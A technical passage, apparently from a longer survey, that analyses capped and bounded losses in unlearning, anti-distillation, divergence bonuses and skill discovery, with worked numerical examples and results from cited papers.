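DPO did not collapse even with three times the training. Adding a reference model to the per-token loss did not help, so DPO's reference model was not what protected it. The figure of 14 collapses in 17 models therefore applies to a loss that pushes far harder than DPO does. Most of the runs also started from base models, which have had no instruction training. When Li and colleagues applied SimPO to an instruction-trained model, using the settings from the SimPO paper, no single token came to dominate. Tripling the training still reduced the share of answers the judge preferred from 63% to 34%.

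In the table, SimPO's low score after the shorter run has a different cause. The lost probability spread thinly over the vocabulary, so the samples became strings of unrelated words, which a test for repetition does not detect.

Training longer on the preferred answers is not enough of a safeguard. When Li and colleagues added an ordinary likelihood term for the preferred response to the driving runs and tripled the training, one token still received 71% of the lost probability, although only 2% of samples were degenerate. Penalising the shared shift directly worked better. In four models, no token received more than 20% of the lost probability, and accuracy at ranking pairs of unseen responses stayed between 94% and 96%.

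A developer who monitors only ranking accuracy would miss all of this. Across 17 runs with Llama 2, models that ranked unseen answers more accurately tended to write answers that two automatic judges rated lower, with rank correlations of −0.78 and −0.79.

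## Capping the loss: clipping and losses that flatten out

DPO withstood longer training because its gradient nearly vanishes once the rejected answer has fallen a little behind the preferred one. A developer can build a similar stopping point into any loss that rewards suppression. The bluntest way is to cap the reward at a fixed value, which researchers did with image classifiers before gradient ascent became common in language models.

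### Cutting off the reward

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Transferable Learning*, wanted to train classifiers that work on one kind of image and fail on another, so that the owner of a model can control what people use it for. Their basic loss is

L_S − min(β, α·L_A).

L_S is the classification loss on the *source* images, where the model should work, and L_A is the same loss on the *auxiliary* images, where it should fail. For images with a single correct label, this loss is normally the average surprisal of that label. The minus sign rewards the model for a high L_A, with α = 0.1 scaling the reward and β = 1.0 capping it. The reward therefore stops growing when L_A reaches 10 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000 for the correct label. Above that point, the second term has zero gradient and only L_S trains the model.

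The full method also multiplies L_A by a measure of how far apart the network's internal features are for the two kinds of image. Without this measure, training might change only the last layers, which an outsider could repair with a few labelled images. Multiplying by the measure also makes the cap much looser. In the paper's formula, the measure is at most 2, and its own scaling factor of 0.1 reduces that to 0.2. The reward is then at most 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 times L_A, so L_A must reach at least 50 nats before the cap applies.

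Wang and colleagues tested the method on five sets of digit images. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy fell by 1.0% to 2.3% on the source images and by 78% to 82% on the blocked ones. For example, the accuracy of a model trained on digits with varied backgrounds fell from 91.3% to 89.2% on its own images and from 97.0% to 11.7% on plain handwritten digits.

They used the same kind of cap when the developer does not know which images to block. A second network generates auxiliary images and is rewarded for making them differ from the source images, up to a limit between 0.1 and 0.5. Without a limit, the images would stop looking like digits. Here the cap sets how different the images become. Accuracy outside the source set fell by 61% to 83%.

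### A small weight instead of a cap

Other researchers left the reward uncapped and gave it a small weight. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*, wanted to prevent *distillation*, in which a "student" network learns to copy the output probabilities of a "teacher". They trained a "nasty teacher" to minimise

cross-entropy − ω·τ²·KL(nasty teacher‖normal teacher),

where the normal teacher is a fixed network, and both networks divide their logits by a temperature τ before the softmax.

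The weight ω was only 0.004 to 0.01, but τ was 4 or 20, so the factor in front of the KL, ωτ², was between 0.064 and 4. The temperature also limits the KL itself. A class that is 13.8 nats below the top class at τ = 1 is only 0.69 nats below it at τ = 20, or half as likely. If none of 100 classes has a larger gap, each has a probability of at least 1/200 at that temperature, and the reverse KL cannot exceed log 200, or 5.3 nats. The cross-entropy keeps the correct class the most likely, so most of the change has to happen among the wrong classes.

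On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, one nasty teacher lost 0.02 percentage points of accuracy. A small student that copied it scored 3.45%, compared with 69.12% when trained without a teacher, but a larger student lost only 2.6 points. *Distilling the Undistillable* (Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues, 2022) later showed that a determined copier could get around much of this protection.

A small weight is less reliable when the reward has no upper limit. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) keeps gradient ascent but uses a smaller step size for it than for training on retained data. Reducing the step size to a tenth has roughly the same effect as raising the retain weight λ to 10. Either change gives the retained data more influence, but gradient ascent keeps pushing on a text even after the model has forgotten it.

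*LUME* (2025) describes another variant, which normalises the gradient-ascent term at every step. This limits how far each step can move the model, but not the total movement over many steps.

### One example can use up the cap

The cap in non-transferable learning applies to an average over images, so a single image can raise it to the cap. Suppose a model classifies a batch of ten images, each showing one of two digits, and gives the correct digit a probability of 0.999 on nine of them and 0.5 on the tenth. We apply gradient ascent to each image's logits separately, with a step size of 1.

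The push on each logit is 1 − p. This is 0.001 for the nine images, while for the tenth it starts at 0.5 and soon rises to almost 1. After about 50 steps, the tenth image has a surprisal of about 100 nats. The batch average is then 10 nats, so the basic cap applies and the push stops for all ten images. The model still recognises the other nine with a probability of 0.9989.

If the developer caps each image's loss before averaging, the tenth image's loss reaches the 10-nat cap after about 6 steps, and the other losses keep rising until they reach it too, which takes about 500 steps. The total reward has the same upper limit as when the developer caps the average, but only the per-image cap makes the model fail on every image.

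Averaging the loss over images could also explain why accuracy on the blocked digit sets ended between 7% and 19%, when a model that avoided the correct digit on every image would score 0%. A model that gives the same answer for every blocked image would be right about 10% of the time, but its average loss can still reach 10 nats if its loss on the images it gets wrong is about 11.

### Losses whose push fades

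A hard cap switches the push off all at once. Other losses reduce it gradually. The simplest, often called the *unlikelihood* loss, is

−log(1 − p),

where p is the probability of the token to be forgotten. It approaches zero as p does and cannot go lower. Its push on the token's logit is p, while that of gradient ascent is 1 − p. At p = 0.9 it therefore pushes nine times as hard as gradient ascent, and at p = 0.001 only a thousandth as hard.

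The next table applies both to the earlier example, in which a model should forget that someone's mother was a "florist".

| Step | "florist", gradient ascent | "florist", unlikelihood | "teacher", gradient ascent | "teacher", unlikelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 3 × 10^−10 | 0.03 | 0.000008 | 0.07 |

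At step 10 the two methods have reached almost the same point. Over the next ten steps, gradient ascent cuts the probability of "florist" by a factor of about 200 million and nearly eliminates "teacher" too. The unlikelihood loss roughly halves the probability of "florist" and leaves "teacher" mostly intact. It would need about 500 steps to bring "florist" down to one in a thousand, but it never stops lowering that probability, because p is never exactly zero.

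Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, proposed the *inverted hinge* loss,

1 + p − p*,

where p* is the probability of the most likely other token. The loss lies between 0 and 2. Differentiating it shows how the logits move in one step, up to the step size:

- The target's logit falls by p(1 − p + p*).
- The runner-up's logit rises by p*(1 + p − p*).
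- The logit of any other token v changes by p(v)·(p − p*), so it rises while the target is ahead and falls once the runner-up is ahead.

When "florist" has fallen to 0.10 and "gardener" has risen to 0.80, the inverted hinge loss still raises the logit of "gardener" by 0.24 and lowers those of "teacher" and "purple". It is designed to concentrate probability on the runner-up, which gradient ascent does only as a side effect. Cha and colleagues want a plausible replacement so that the text stays fluent. But the loss reaches zero only when the model gives "gardener" a probability of 1. If the runner-up were "flower seller", training would teach the model the secret in other words.

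The inverted hinge also starts slowly on tokens that the model knows well. At p = 0.999 the push is at most about 0.002, compared with 0.999 for the unlikelihood loss. This may partly explain why Cha and colleagues needed many updates to forget texts when they trained only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a frozen model. They attribute this to the adapters' random starting values and limited flexibility, so they start the adapters from the weights that matter most for the forget set.

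### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, is a fading loss for whole answers. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, derived it from DPO by leaving out the preferred answer:

(2/β)·log[1 + (π(y)/q(y))^β],

where q is the model before unlearning. The gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by

W = 2π(y)^β / [π(y)^β + q(y)^β].

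W is 1 at the start and approaches 0 as the answer becomes unlikely. The loss starts at (2/β)·log 2 and cannot fall below zero, so at β = 0.1 suppressing an answer can lower it by at most 13.9. As β approaches zero, this limit grows without bound and the gradient becomes that of gradient ascent.

β determines when the fading starts to matter. Suppose gradient ascent lowers an answer's log-probability by 2 nats per step, as it eventually did for "florist". The table shows how many steps each method takes to lower it by a given amount.

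| Fall in log-probability | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 nats | 5 steps | 7 steps |
| 50 nats | 25 steps | about 380 steps |
| 100 nats | 50 steps | about 55,000 steps |

Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this result for logistic regression, assuming there are at least as many weights as texts to forget and the texts have little in common. The distance from the original weights grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent and logarithmically under NPO, so NPO's weights still drift without limit even though its loss is bounded. They suspect that some such drift is unavoidable in unlearning.

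The next table compares the push on a token whose probability has fallen from 0.9 before unlearning to one in a million. The hard-cap figures use the basic formula with α = 0.1 and a separate cap for each example.

| Loss | Lowest possible value | Push on the token's logit | Does the push ever stop? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient ascent | None | 1.00 | No |
| Gradient ascent, a tenth of the weight | None | 0.10 | No |
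| Hard cap at 10 nats | −1 | 0 | Yes, at 10 nats |
| NPO, β = 0.1 | 0 | 0.40 | No, it fades slowly |
| Unlikelihood | 0 | 0.000001 | No, it fades quickly |
| Inverted hinge | 0 | 0.000002 or less | No, it fades quickly |

Only the hard cap both bounds the reward and makes the gradient zero once the divergence reaches a finite threshold. *BLADE* (2026) uses another bounded, entropy-based loss, whose maximum is a fixed fraction of the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

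The optimiser can also undo some of the fading. The theorem assumes plain gradient descent, but the language-model experiments used AdamW, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. Zhang and colleagues point out that multiplying the whole loss by a constant therefore makes no difference. By the same reasoning, if the gradients for every answer fade at the same rate and the loss has no other term, AdamW will undo much of the fading. A retain term prevents this, because its gradients do not fade with the others.

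In experiments with Llama 2 7B on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, NPO prevented the collapse. When the task was to forget 1% of the data, gradient ascent gave its best result at the sixth update and then deteriorated rapidly, while NPO's results levelled off. At 10%, NPO with a retain term was the only method that kept most of the model's utility and also passed the benchmark's statistical test of similarity to a model that had never seen the forgotten data. With retain weights of 5 and 12, it also passed at 50% and 90%.

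Zhang and colleagues also measured the KL between the unlearned and original models on the forget set. It exploded under gradient ascent but settled at a moderate level under NPO, and the NPO-trained model gave fluent but incorrect answers. They conclude that this KL may be a poor quantity to maximise, although some earlier unlearning methods did so.

The advantage does not appear in every experiment. *H2DF* (Yao, 2026) found almost no difference between NPO and gradient ascent when Qwen2.5 1.5B was trained to forget 5% of TOFU. The average loss per token on forgotten answers rose from 1.004 to 1.561 with NPO and to 1.560 with gradient ascent, and the losses on retained answers matched to within 0.002. These changes are small, and with a low β, NPO's gradient would hardly have begun to shrink.

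### Pulling the loss back into a target range

If training makes a text far too unlikely, these losses may stop pushing its probability down, or push less, but none of them raises it again. Such an overshoot can easily happen because the model uses the same weights for all texts. Yao's method, H2DF, adds a push in the opposite direction.

It first measures the average surprisal per token, s, on similar texts that were not in the training data. In Yao's experiments with news articles, the median of these values becomes the lower limit a of a target range, and the 90th percentile becomes the upper limit b. The push that raises s for a forgotten text is then

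σ((a − s)/τ) − γ·σ((s − b)/τ),

where σ is the function used in DPO, τ = 0.25 sets how gradually the forces change, and γ = 0.5 makes the restoring force half as strong as the forgetting force. Yao illustrates the method with a range from 1.4 to 2.2 nats. With the settings above, a text at 0.4 gets an upward push of 0.98, and a text at 3.0 gets a downward push of 0.48. The forces cancel at about 1.90, so training has a finite resting point for each text.

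Because s is an average over tokens, a ten-token answer can reach 1.4 nats through a single token with a surprisal of 14 nats. That is fine if the token is the name the model should forget, but much less useful if it is the first word of the sentence.

In the news experiments, Yao compared this loss with a version without the restoring force. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B on a validation set. In a fuller evaluation on that set, the original model's loss on retained text was about 0.76.

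| Version | Step | Below the range | Inside | Above | Loss on retained text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With restoring force | 40 | 57.5% | 12.5% | 30.0% | 1.598 |
| With restoring force | 50 | 28.0% | 16.0% | 56.0% | 1.852 |
| Without | 40 | 43.5% | 9.5% | 47.0% | 1.790 |
| Without | 50 | 12.5% | 8.0% | 79.5% | 2.171 |

The restoring force reduces overshooting, but few texts end up inside the range, probably because they share weights. If every update moved all the texts together, only the total force would matter, and giving each text its own target would not help much. At step 50, 28% of the texts push upwards at up to full strength and 56% push downwards at up to half strength, so the two sides roughly cancel even though most texts are above the range.

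Adding occasional training on retained text caused the opposite problem and left 90.5% of the texts below the range. The random seed mattered too. With one of three seeds, 93% of the texts were still below the range after 50 steps.

On TOFU, Yao used only the lower limit and trained H2DF on retained data at every tenth step. H2DF performed about as well as GradDiff, which trained on retained data at every step. Averaged over three seeds, H2DF had a loss of 1.528 on forgotten answers and 1.165 on retained answers, compared with 1.499 and 1.162 for GradDiff. Plain gradient ascent forgot slightly more, with a loss of 1.595 on forgotten answers, but its results varied about four times as much between seeds. The case for a target range therefore depends more on control than on better average results.

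### Forgetting that stops too early

A push that weakens as the model forgets protects the rest of the model, but it can also stop before the model has forgotten enough. Suppose that lowering one shared weight reduces the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), of two tokens equally. The token to forget has probability p = 0.90, and the token to retain has probability q = 0.999. The unlikelihood loss pushes the weight down with force p, and the ordinary loss on the retained token pushes it back up with force 1 − q.

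The forces balance when the model still gives the forgotten token a probability of 8.7% and the retained token has dropped to 91.3%. If the retain loss has ten times the weight, they balance with the forgotten token at 26% and the retained one at 97%. More training does not change either result. A real network can usually separate the two tokens better than a single weight can, so this is close to a worst case.

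Yin and colleagues looked for the same problem in their comparison of fourteen unlearning methods. At the most uncertain position in each answer, they measured the *margin*, the log-probability of the correct token minus that of its strongest rival. In a 1-billion-parameter model that had never seen the forgotten data, the margin was −4.01, so the rival was about 55 times as likely as the correct token. After NPO, the margin was −2.03, and the rival was about 8 times as likely. After SimNPO, the variant without a reference model, the margin was −0.59, and the rival was less than twice as likely.

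In 41 of 42 cases across three model sizes, the margin stayed above that of the model trained without the data. Yin and colleagues call this gap the *margin cliff*. The exception was the 8-billion-parameter GradDiff model, whose general abilities had collapsed.

Yin and colleagues explain the cliff partly by the fading push: once a token has become unlikely, the retain term outweighs it. Their relearning results only partly support this explanation. After retraining each 1-billion-parameter model on twenty forgotten examples, they scored it from 0 to 1 by how much its answers to the other forgotten questions overlapped with the original ones. NPO scored 0.348, but RMU, whose push does not fade, scored 0.471. The ten methods with a fading push average 0.41 and the other four average 0.43, so knowledge is easy to relearn with either kind of loss. They accept that their mechanism does not cover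 those four methods, for which they assume that the retain term holds the margin up.

Their remedy, Margin Calibration, continues training with an additional loss on each token's margin m:

(1/κ)·log[1 + exp(κ·(m − m_ref))], with κ = 5,

where m_ref is the margin in the model that never saw the forgotten data. The push on the margin is σ(κ·(m − m_ref)), which does not depend on how unlikely the token already is. It stays close to 1 while the margin is well above m_ref and fades only below it. A second term limits changes on unrelated instructions by penalising KL from the reference model.

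After this extra training, relearning scores improved for all fourteen methods, with the average falling from 0.41 to 0.18, but average utility on TOFU also fell, from 0.27 to 0.11. A model that no longer works can also have a low relearning score. RMU's score reached 0.029, but its utility was 0.000. The damage was less general in larger models, where scores on the MMLU exam stayed within 0.03 of their earlier level for eleven of the fourteen methods.

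Margin Calibration also has no restoring force, and it overshot far. At the smallest model size, the margins ended an average of 30.8 nats below those of the model that had never seen the data. Such extreme suppression can itself reveal which texts the developer removed. Yin and colleagues ran five tests for whether a text was in the training data, and measured how far each test's accuracy score was from chance in either direction. The average distance barely changed, from 0.33 before the extra training to 0.32 after it, because many of the forgotten texts now stood out as unusually unlikely instead of unusually likely.

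## Jensen–Shannon, total variation and other bounded measures

Jensen–Shannon divergence and total variation have maximum values of 0.693 and 1, respectively, so a developer can reward either one without having to choose a cap. The maximum then limits how much task reward the best policy can give up to increase the divergence.

### The most that a bounded bonus can cost

Call the ceiling M. Let π₁ be the policy with the highest expected reward, and let π₂ be the policy that maximises E_π[r] + β·D(π‖q). On this combined objective π₂ scores at least as high as π₁:

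E_π₂[r] + β·D(π₂‖q) ≥ E_π₁[r] + β·D(π₁‖q).

Rearranging gives the reward that π₂ gives up:

E_π₁[r] − E_π₂[r] ≤ β·[D(π₂‖q) − D(π₁‖q)] ≤ β·M.

The proof assumes only that D lies between 0 and M, so it covers any bounded bonus, including per-token averages and diversity scores that are not f-divergences. If training stops at a policy whose combined score is δ below the maximum, the loss is at most βM + δ.

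A developer can limit the loss of reward to 0.1 by setting β to 0.1 for total variation or 0.144 for Jensen–Shannon, however long the texts are. Reverse KL would require a β of about 0.00005 for the 100-token text with a surprisal of 1,842 nats, and a smaller β for a longer text.

### The four responses again

In the earlier example, a model had two good responses (A and B), a poor one (C) and gibberish (D). Rewarding reverse KL made "always A" the best policy up to β ≈ 0.156 and "always D" above it. Jensen–Shannon and total variation are also convex, so one of the four policies that always give a single response is again optimal.

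| Policy | Reward | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon | Total variation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always A | 1 | 0.51 | 0.164 | 0.400 |
| Always B | 0.8 | 1.20 | 0.342 | 0.700 |
| Always C | 0.2 | 2.31 | 0.527 | 0.901 |
| Always D | 0 | 6.91 | 0.689 | 0.999 |

With Jensen–Shannon, A is best until β reaches about 1.12, B is best from there to about 2.30, and D is best above that. With total variation, the switches occur at about 0.67 and 2.68. B is best over a wide range of β with both measures, though it was never best with reverse KL.

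This is because extra rarity adds less and less divergence under a bounded measure. Moving from A to B lowers the reward by 0.2, and moving from B to D lowers it by another 0.8, four times as much. B is therefore skipped only if the second move adds more than four times as much divergence as the first. Under reverse KL it adds eight times as much. Under Jensen–Shannon it adds about twice as much, and under total variation the two moves add almost the same amount.

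Lengthening the gibberish in D from one token to 100 barely moves the switch from B to D, which goes from 2.30 to 2.28 for Jensen–Shannon and from 2.68 to 2.67 for total variation. Under reverse KL, the same change cut the threshold for D from 0.156 to 0.00145.

The guarantee is much weaker at the values of β that select B. At β = 1.12, the Jensen–Shannon bound allows a loss of 0.78, although the actual loss is 0.2. At β = 0.144, the bound limits the loss to 0.1, but the best policy is still "always A", so the bonus has no effect. A developer who wants B has to raise β well above the values that guarantee a small loss, and above 2.30 the result is gibberish again.

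Training may also miss B when B is the best policy. If training starts at q and follows the exact gradient, it moves towards A for any β, as it did under reverse KL. If it starts instead from a policy that gives each response a probability of 0.25, the exact gradient for Jensen–Shannon at β = 1.5 leads to B.

Under Jensen–Shannon, every corner is still a local maximum, so a policy that reaches "always D" stays there. Total variation removes some of these local maxima. Moving a small probability ε from D to A raises the expected reward by ε and lowers total variation by ε, so "always D" is a local maximum only if β is at least 1.

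### Where the push disappears

For any f-divergence, the derivative with respect to the logit of output j is

π(j)·[f′(t_j) − Σ π(k)·f′(t_k)],

where t is the ratio π/q and f′ is the slope of f. For reverse KL the slope is log t + 1, which keeps growing. For Jensen–Shannon it is ½ log(2t/(t + 1)), which levels off at 0.347.

Jensen–Shannon divergence hardly distinguishes between responses that are all far less likely under the reference than under the policy. Suppose a policy splits its probability evenly between two responses, X and Y, to which the reference gives probabilities of 10^−6 and 10^−12. Rewarding reverse KL raises the logit of Y, the rarer response under the reference, with a gradient of 3.45, compared with 2.5 × 10^−7 for Jensen–Shannon.

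All policies whose support is disjoint from the reference's get the same full bonus of β·M, so only the task reward separates them. This improves on reverse KL because the bonus no longer favours the rarest outputs or penalises randomness among new ones. The disadvantage is that when the task reward is also zero for every new output, as it often is early in training, the objective does not favour a promising new strategy over noise.

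Researchers first ran into this flatness when minimising Jensen–Shannon. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to produce images and a discriminator to tell them from real ones. With a perfect discriminator, the generator's original loss equals twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between real and generated images, minus a constant. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved that this divergence is exactly log 2 when the two kinds of image lie on thin surfaces that do not line up, however close the surfaces are. Both KLs are then infinite.

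They tested the consequences by freezing a generator after 1, 10 and 25 passes over the data and training a new discriminator each time. The discriminator sometimes reached perfect accuracy in fewer than 50 steps, even when the generator's images looked very good. The generator's gradient shrank by five orders of magnitude in what they call the best case.

Practitioners had already adopted a different generator loss to avoid this. Arjovsky and Bottou showed that, at each step, its gradient is that of

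KL(π‖q) − 2·JS(π‖q),

where π is the distribution of generated images and q that of real ones. The second term rewards the generator for being different from the data, which they describe as an apparent fault. A little algebra shows that it does less harm than it seems to. With m = (π + q)/2, the whole expression equals 2·KL(m‖q), which is never negative and is zero only when π = q. In the yes/no example it is 0.511 − 0.204 = 0.307. The reward for difference can never outweigh the penalty that comes with it. The replacement loss had another problem, however: its gradients grew larger and noisier as the discriminator improved, and following them made the images worse.

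### Long outputs reach the ceiling quickly

Sequence-level measures saturate even when each token's distribution has changed only moderately. The *Bhattacharyya coefficient*, Σ √(π·q), measures the overlap between two distributions, from 0 if they are disjoint to 1 if they are identical. The coefficients of independent choices multiply, so the overlap shrinks towards 0 as the sequence gets longer. Jensen–Shannon is always at least (1 − overlap) × log 2, so it approaches its maximum of log 2.

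Suppose the reference answers "yes" to each of many separate questions 90% of the time, and the policy does so 64% of the time. The overlap on a single question is then about 0.95.

| Number of questions | Overlap | Jensen–Shannon, as a share of its ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.95 | 7% |
| 10 | 0.60 | at least 40% |
| 50 | 0.077 | at least 92% |
| 100 | 0.006 | at least 99.4% |

The same multiplication applies to a language model whose next-token overlap with the reference is 0.95 after every possible prefix, so its bonus is close to the maximum by 100 tokens. If the policy in the table then moved from 64% to 50%, its sequence-level Jensen–Shannon divergence over 100 questions could rise by at most 0.6% of the ceiling.

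A model can also earn almost the full bonus by losing all its variety and always writing the same ordinary essay. If the reference spreads its probability over a huge number of ordinary essays, each with a surprisal of about 200 nats, this policy is almost disjoint from it, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only about 10^−85 below its ceiling. Gibberish could raise the divergence by at most that much, so β would have to be around 10^85 before gibberish overtook an essay whose reward is higher by 1. As a result, the bonus doesn't drive long texts towards gibberish at any realistic β, but it also has almost no influence on which essay is best.

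Averaging Jensen–Shannon over tokens avoids this saturation. In the yes/no example, the average is 0.049 when the policy says "yes" 64% of the time and 0.102 at 50%, regardless of the number of questions. The ceiling is still 0.693, so the bound on lost reward still holds. But the average gives every token the same weight, so changing one token completely in a 100-token answer adds at most 0.007 directly, even if that token is "not". Rewording every sentence without changing its meaning can add far more.

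*Forgetting-MarI* (Xu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) uses such an average in unlearning, but minimises it. The method compares a model's next-token probabilities on the texts to be retained with its probabilities on those texts and the forget set combined. If the two are the same, the forget set adds nothing detectable. The paper lists boundedness among the advantages of Jensen–Shannon over KL for this purpose.

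Position-by-position comparisons can be noisy when the texts differ in length or structure, so Xu and colleagues also offer a pooled version, which averages the probabilities over all positions before comparing them. The pooled value never exceeds the position-by-position one, and it can miss real differences. If one model always writes "yes no" and another always writes "no yes", the position-by-position average is at its maximum while the pooled value is zero. A developer who rewarded the pooled version would give no credit for changing the order of events.

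### A diversity score stuck near 1

Zhou and colleagues report a clear case of saturation in the strategy game StarCraft II. On one hard map, two large walking machines must defeat 64 smaller enemies. The researchers trained sets of policies with several methods, counted the strategies they could tell apart by watching, and computed a bounded score called Population Diversity.

| Method | Distinct strategies | Population Diversity |
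| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated training with no diversity bonus | 1 | 0.981 |
| Population with a cross-entropy bonus | 2 | 1.000 |
| DvD, which rewards Population Diversity itself | 3 | 1.000 |
| RSPO, their own method | 4 | 1.000 |

The score is the determinant of a table of pairwise similarities between the policies, with 1s on the diagonal. It is 0 if two policies are identical and 1 if no two have any similarity. For this game, Zhou and colleagues computed the similarities from the policies' log-probabilities for each action. They suggest that tiny differences inflate the score. For example, a unit that attacks and then moves looks the same to a viewer as one that moves and then attacks, but their action probabilities differ greatly at each moment.

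Counting strategies by eye is also imprecise. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhou and colleagues say that repeated training found two strategies on this map, clearing the enemies from the left and clearing them from the right. Still, a score is of little use as a reward if it can rise by at most 0.019 above its value for policies that look identical.

Results from simulated robots suggest that the similarity function's width matters. On Half-Cheetah, a simple two-legged runner, scores ranged from 0.003 to 0.359, wide enough to distinguish the methods. On Humanoid, a more complex body, they ranged only from 0.965 to 1.000. Zhou and colleagues made the similarity function's denominator ten times larger when comparing different settings of their own method on Humanoid. Scores for pairs of policies then ranged from 0.604 to 0.748. Widening the function can therefore undo some of the saturation, but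 a developer has to find a suitable width for each task.

Trajectory Diversity, which Andrei Lupu and colleagues introduced in 2021 for cooperative games, rewards an approximate Jensen–Shannon divergence between the action sequences of several policies. It discounts some actions relative to others, which should delay saturation because fewer actions then contribute fully to the product that drives the overlap towards zero.

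In tests by Zhou and colleagues, Trajectory Diversity found three distinct strategies on the hard map and one on an easy map, where two marines fight a single enemy. Repeated training with no bonus found two on each, and RSPO found four on each. The Jensen–Shannon bonus thus helped on the hard map and may have hurt on the easy one. The counts are small, and Zhou and colleagues developed RSPO, a competing method, so these results cannot settle how well Trajectory Diversity works in general.

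### Telling skills apart

The same ceiling appears in *skill discovery*, where a robot learns a set of behaviours without any task reward. Before each episode, the training program picks a label z at random, and the policy acts according to that label. A common objective is the *mutual information* between the label and the states that the robot visits:

I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S).

The mutual information between the skill label Z and the state S is the amount by which seeing a state reduces uncertainty about the label. With N equally likely labels, H(Z) is log N and H(Z|S) is at least zero, so the mutual information is at most log N. For two skills, it equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their state distributions. For N skills, it is the average skewed KL divergence from each skill's state distribution to an equal mixture of all N, where λ = 1/N is the weight of the skill's own distribution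 in the mixture.

With 16 skills, the maximum is 2.77. A robot can reach it by running in 16 different directions, or by standing still and holding one leg at 16 slightly different angles, if its sensors can tell the angles apart. Standing still is usually easier to learn.

*Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2022) reports this behaviour in Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Two methods based on mutual information, DIAYN and DADS, learned only to take up various poses. Those runs used continuous labels, for which log N is not the limit, but one common form of the training objective for such labels still has a maximum. It is −½·E‖z − μ(s)‖² plus a constant, where μ is a network that guesses the label z from the state s, and it reaches its maximum as soon as the guesses are perfect.

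The paper attributes the problem to scale invariance, which is more general than the ceiling. Rescaling the states does not change mutual information, which depends only on whether the skills are distinguishable. Skills that move a robot to points a millimetre apart can therefore score as well as skills that move it to points a mile apart. KL has the same property even without a ceiling, so removing the ceiling would not by itself make a robot walk.

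### Measuring distance

Some measures take account of how far apart two outcomes are. The *Wasserstein distance* is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. *Maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, compares the average similarity of samples within each distribution with the average similarity across the two. If the similarity of two outcomes at distance d is exp(−d²/2), the squared MMD cannot exceed 2.

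The table compares two policies that each always end in a single state.

| Distance between the states | Jensen–Shannon | Squared MMD | Wasserstein |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.010 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.787 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.693 | 1.978 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.693 | 2.000 | 10 |

Jensen–Shannon is at its ceiling from the first row. MMD grows with distance at first and then saturates, while the Wasserstein distance keeps growing.

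Masood and Doshi-Velez (2019) trained policies one after another in *Diversity-Inducing Policy Gradient*, starting each from random weights and giving it a bonus for its squared MMD from the most similar earlier policy. The bonus compared whole trajectories, with the states and actions from every step joined into one long vector. Long trajectories can therefore saturate this measure too. A difference of 0.3 at each of 100 steps gives a total distance of 3, already at 99% of the ceiling.

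On navigation and robot tasks, Masood and Doshi-Velez's MMD method generally earned about as much reward as repeated training without a bonus, and it needed fewer policies to find the different solutions. Two competing methods produced trajectories with almost no overlap but earned much lower rewards. Masood and Doshi-Velez conclude that such diversity has little value. In later tests by Zhou and colleagues, the MMD method found two strategies on each StarCraft map, no more than training without a bonus did.

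For skill discovery, the 2022 method of Park and colleagues, LSD, gives up on identifying the label. Instead, it trains a network φ that maps states to vectors and rewards the robot for

(φ(final state) − φ(first state)) · z,

which is large if the robot has travelled far in the direction of its label. On its own, this objective is as defective as gradient ascent, because φ can grow without limit while the robot stands still. LSD prevents this with a *Lipschitz constraint*: the distance between φ(x) and φ(y) may never exceed the distance between the states x and y. The robot can then raise its reward indefinitely only by actually moving further.

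Ordinary distance works poorly when the robot sees only camera images, since two images can differ in many pixels while showing nearly the same situation. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) therefore replaces it with *temporal distance*, the smallest number of steps the robot needs to get from one state to another. The constraint then lets φ change by at most 1 per step, so with a label vector of length 1, an episode of 200 steps can earn at most 200. The objective is still bounded, but the robot has to travel as far as it can to reach the bound.

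Of the methods tested, only METRA learned to move around from images alone in both the four-legged robot and humanoid environments. Park and colleagues acknowledge that its distance measure is limited. It treats the journey between two states as no longer than it is in the easier direction, so it understates one-way changes such as falling off a ledge.

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) dispute the explanation for METRA's success in *Can a MISL Fly?*. They point out that METRA's training procedure uses one Lagrange multiplier for all pairs of states, so it limits only the average squared change in φ, not each change. They show that the resulting objective for φ approximates a standard lower bound on mutual information. In their analysis, the robot's reward amounts to another such bound plus a term that encourages exploration.

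They used that basis to build a simpler method, contrastive successor features, which performed about as well as METRA on six control tasks. If they are right, mutual information can work as long as something else rewards the robot for exploring. Both sides agree that rewarding distinguishable behaviour alone is not enough.

An agent that travels far can still change things the developer wanted left alone. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) trains each skill to control particular variables while minimising side effects on others. An earlier method, DUSDi, similarly rewarded mutual information with the target variables and penalised it with the rest. Focused Skill Discovery also works with distance-based methods such as LSD.

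Temporal distance is hard to apply to language models. When a model writes one token at a time, any 100-token text ends 100 steps from the prompt, whether it is a new argument or a random string.

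## Giving the model a target instead of only something to avoid

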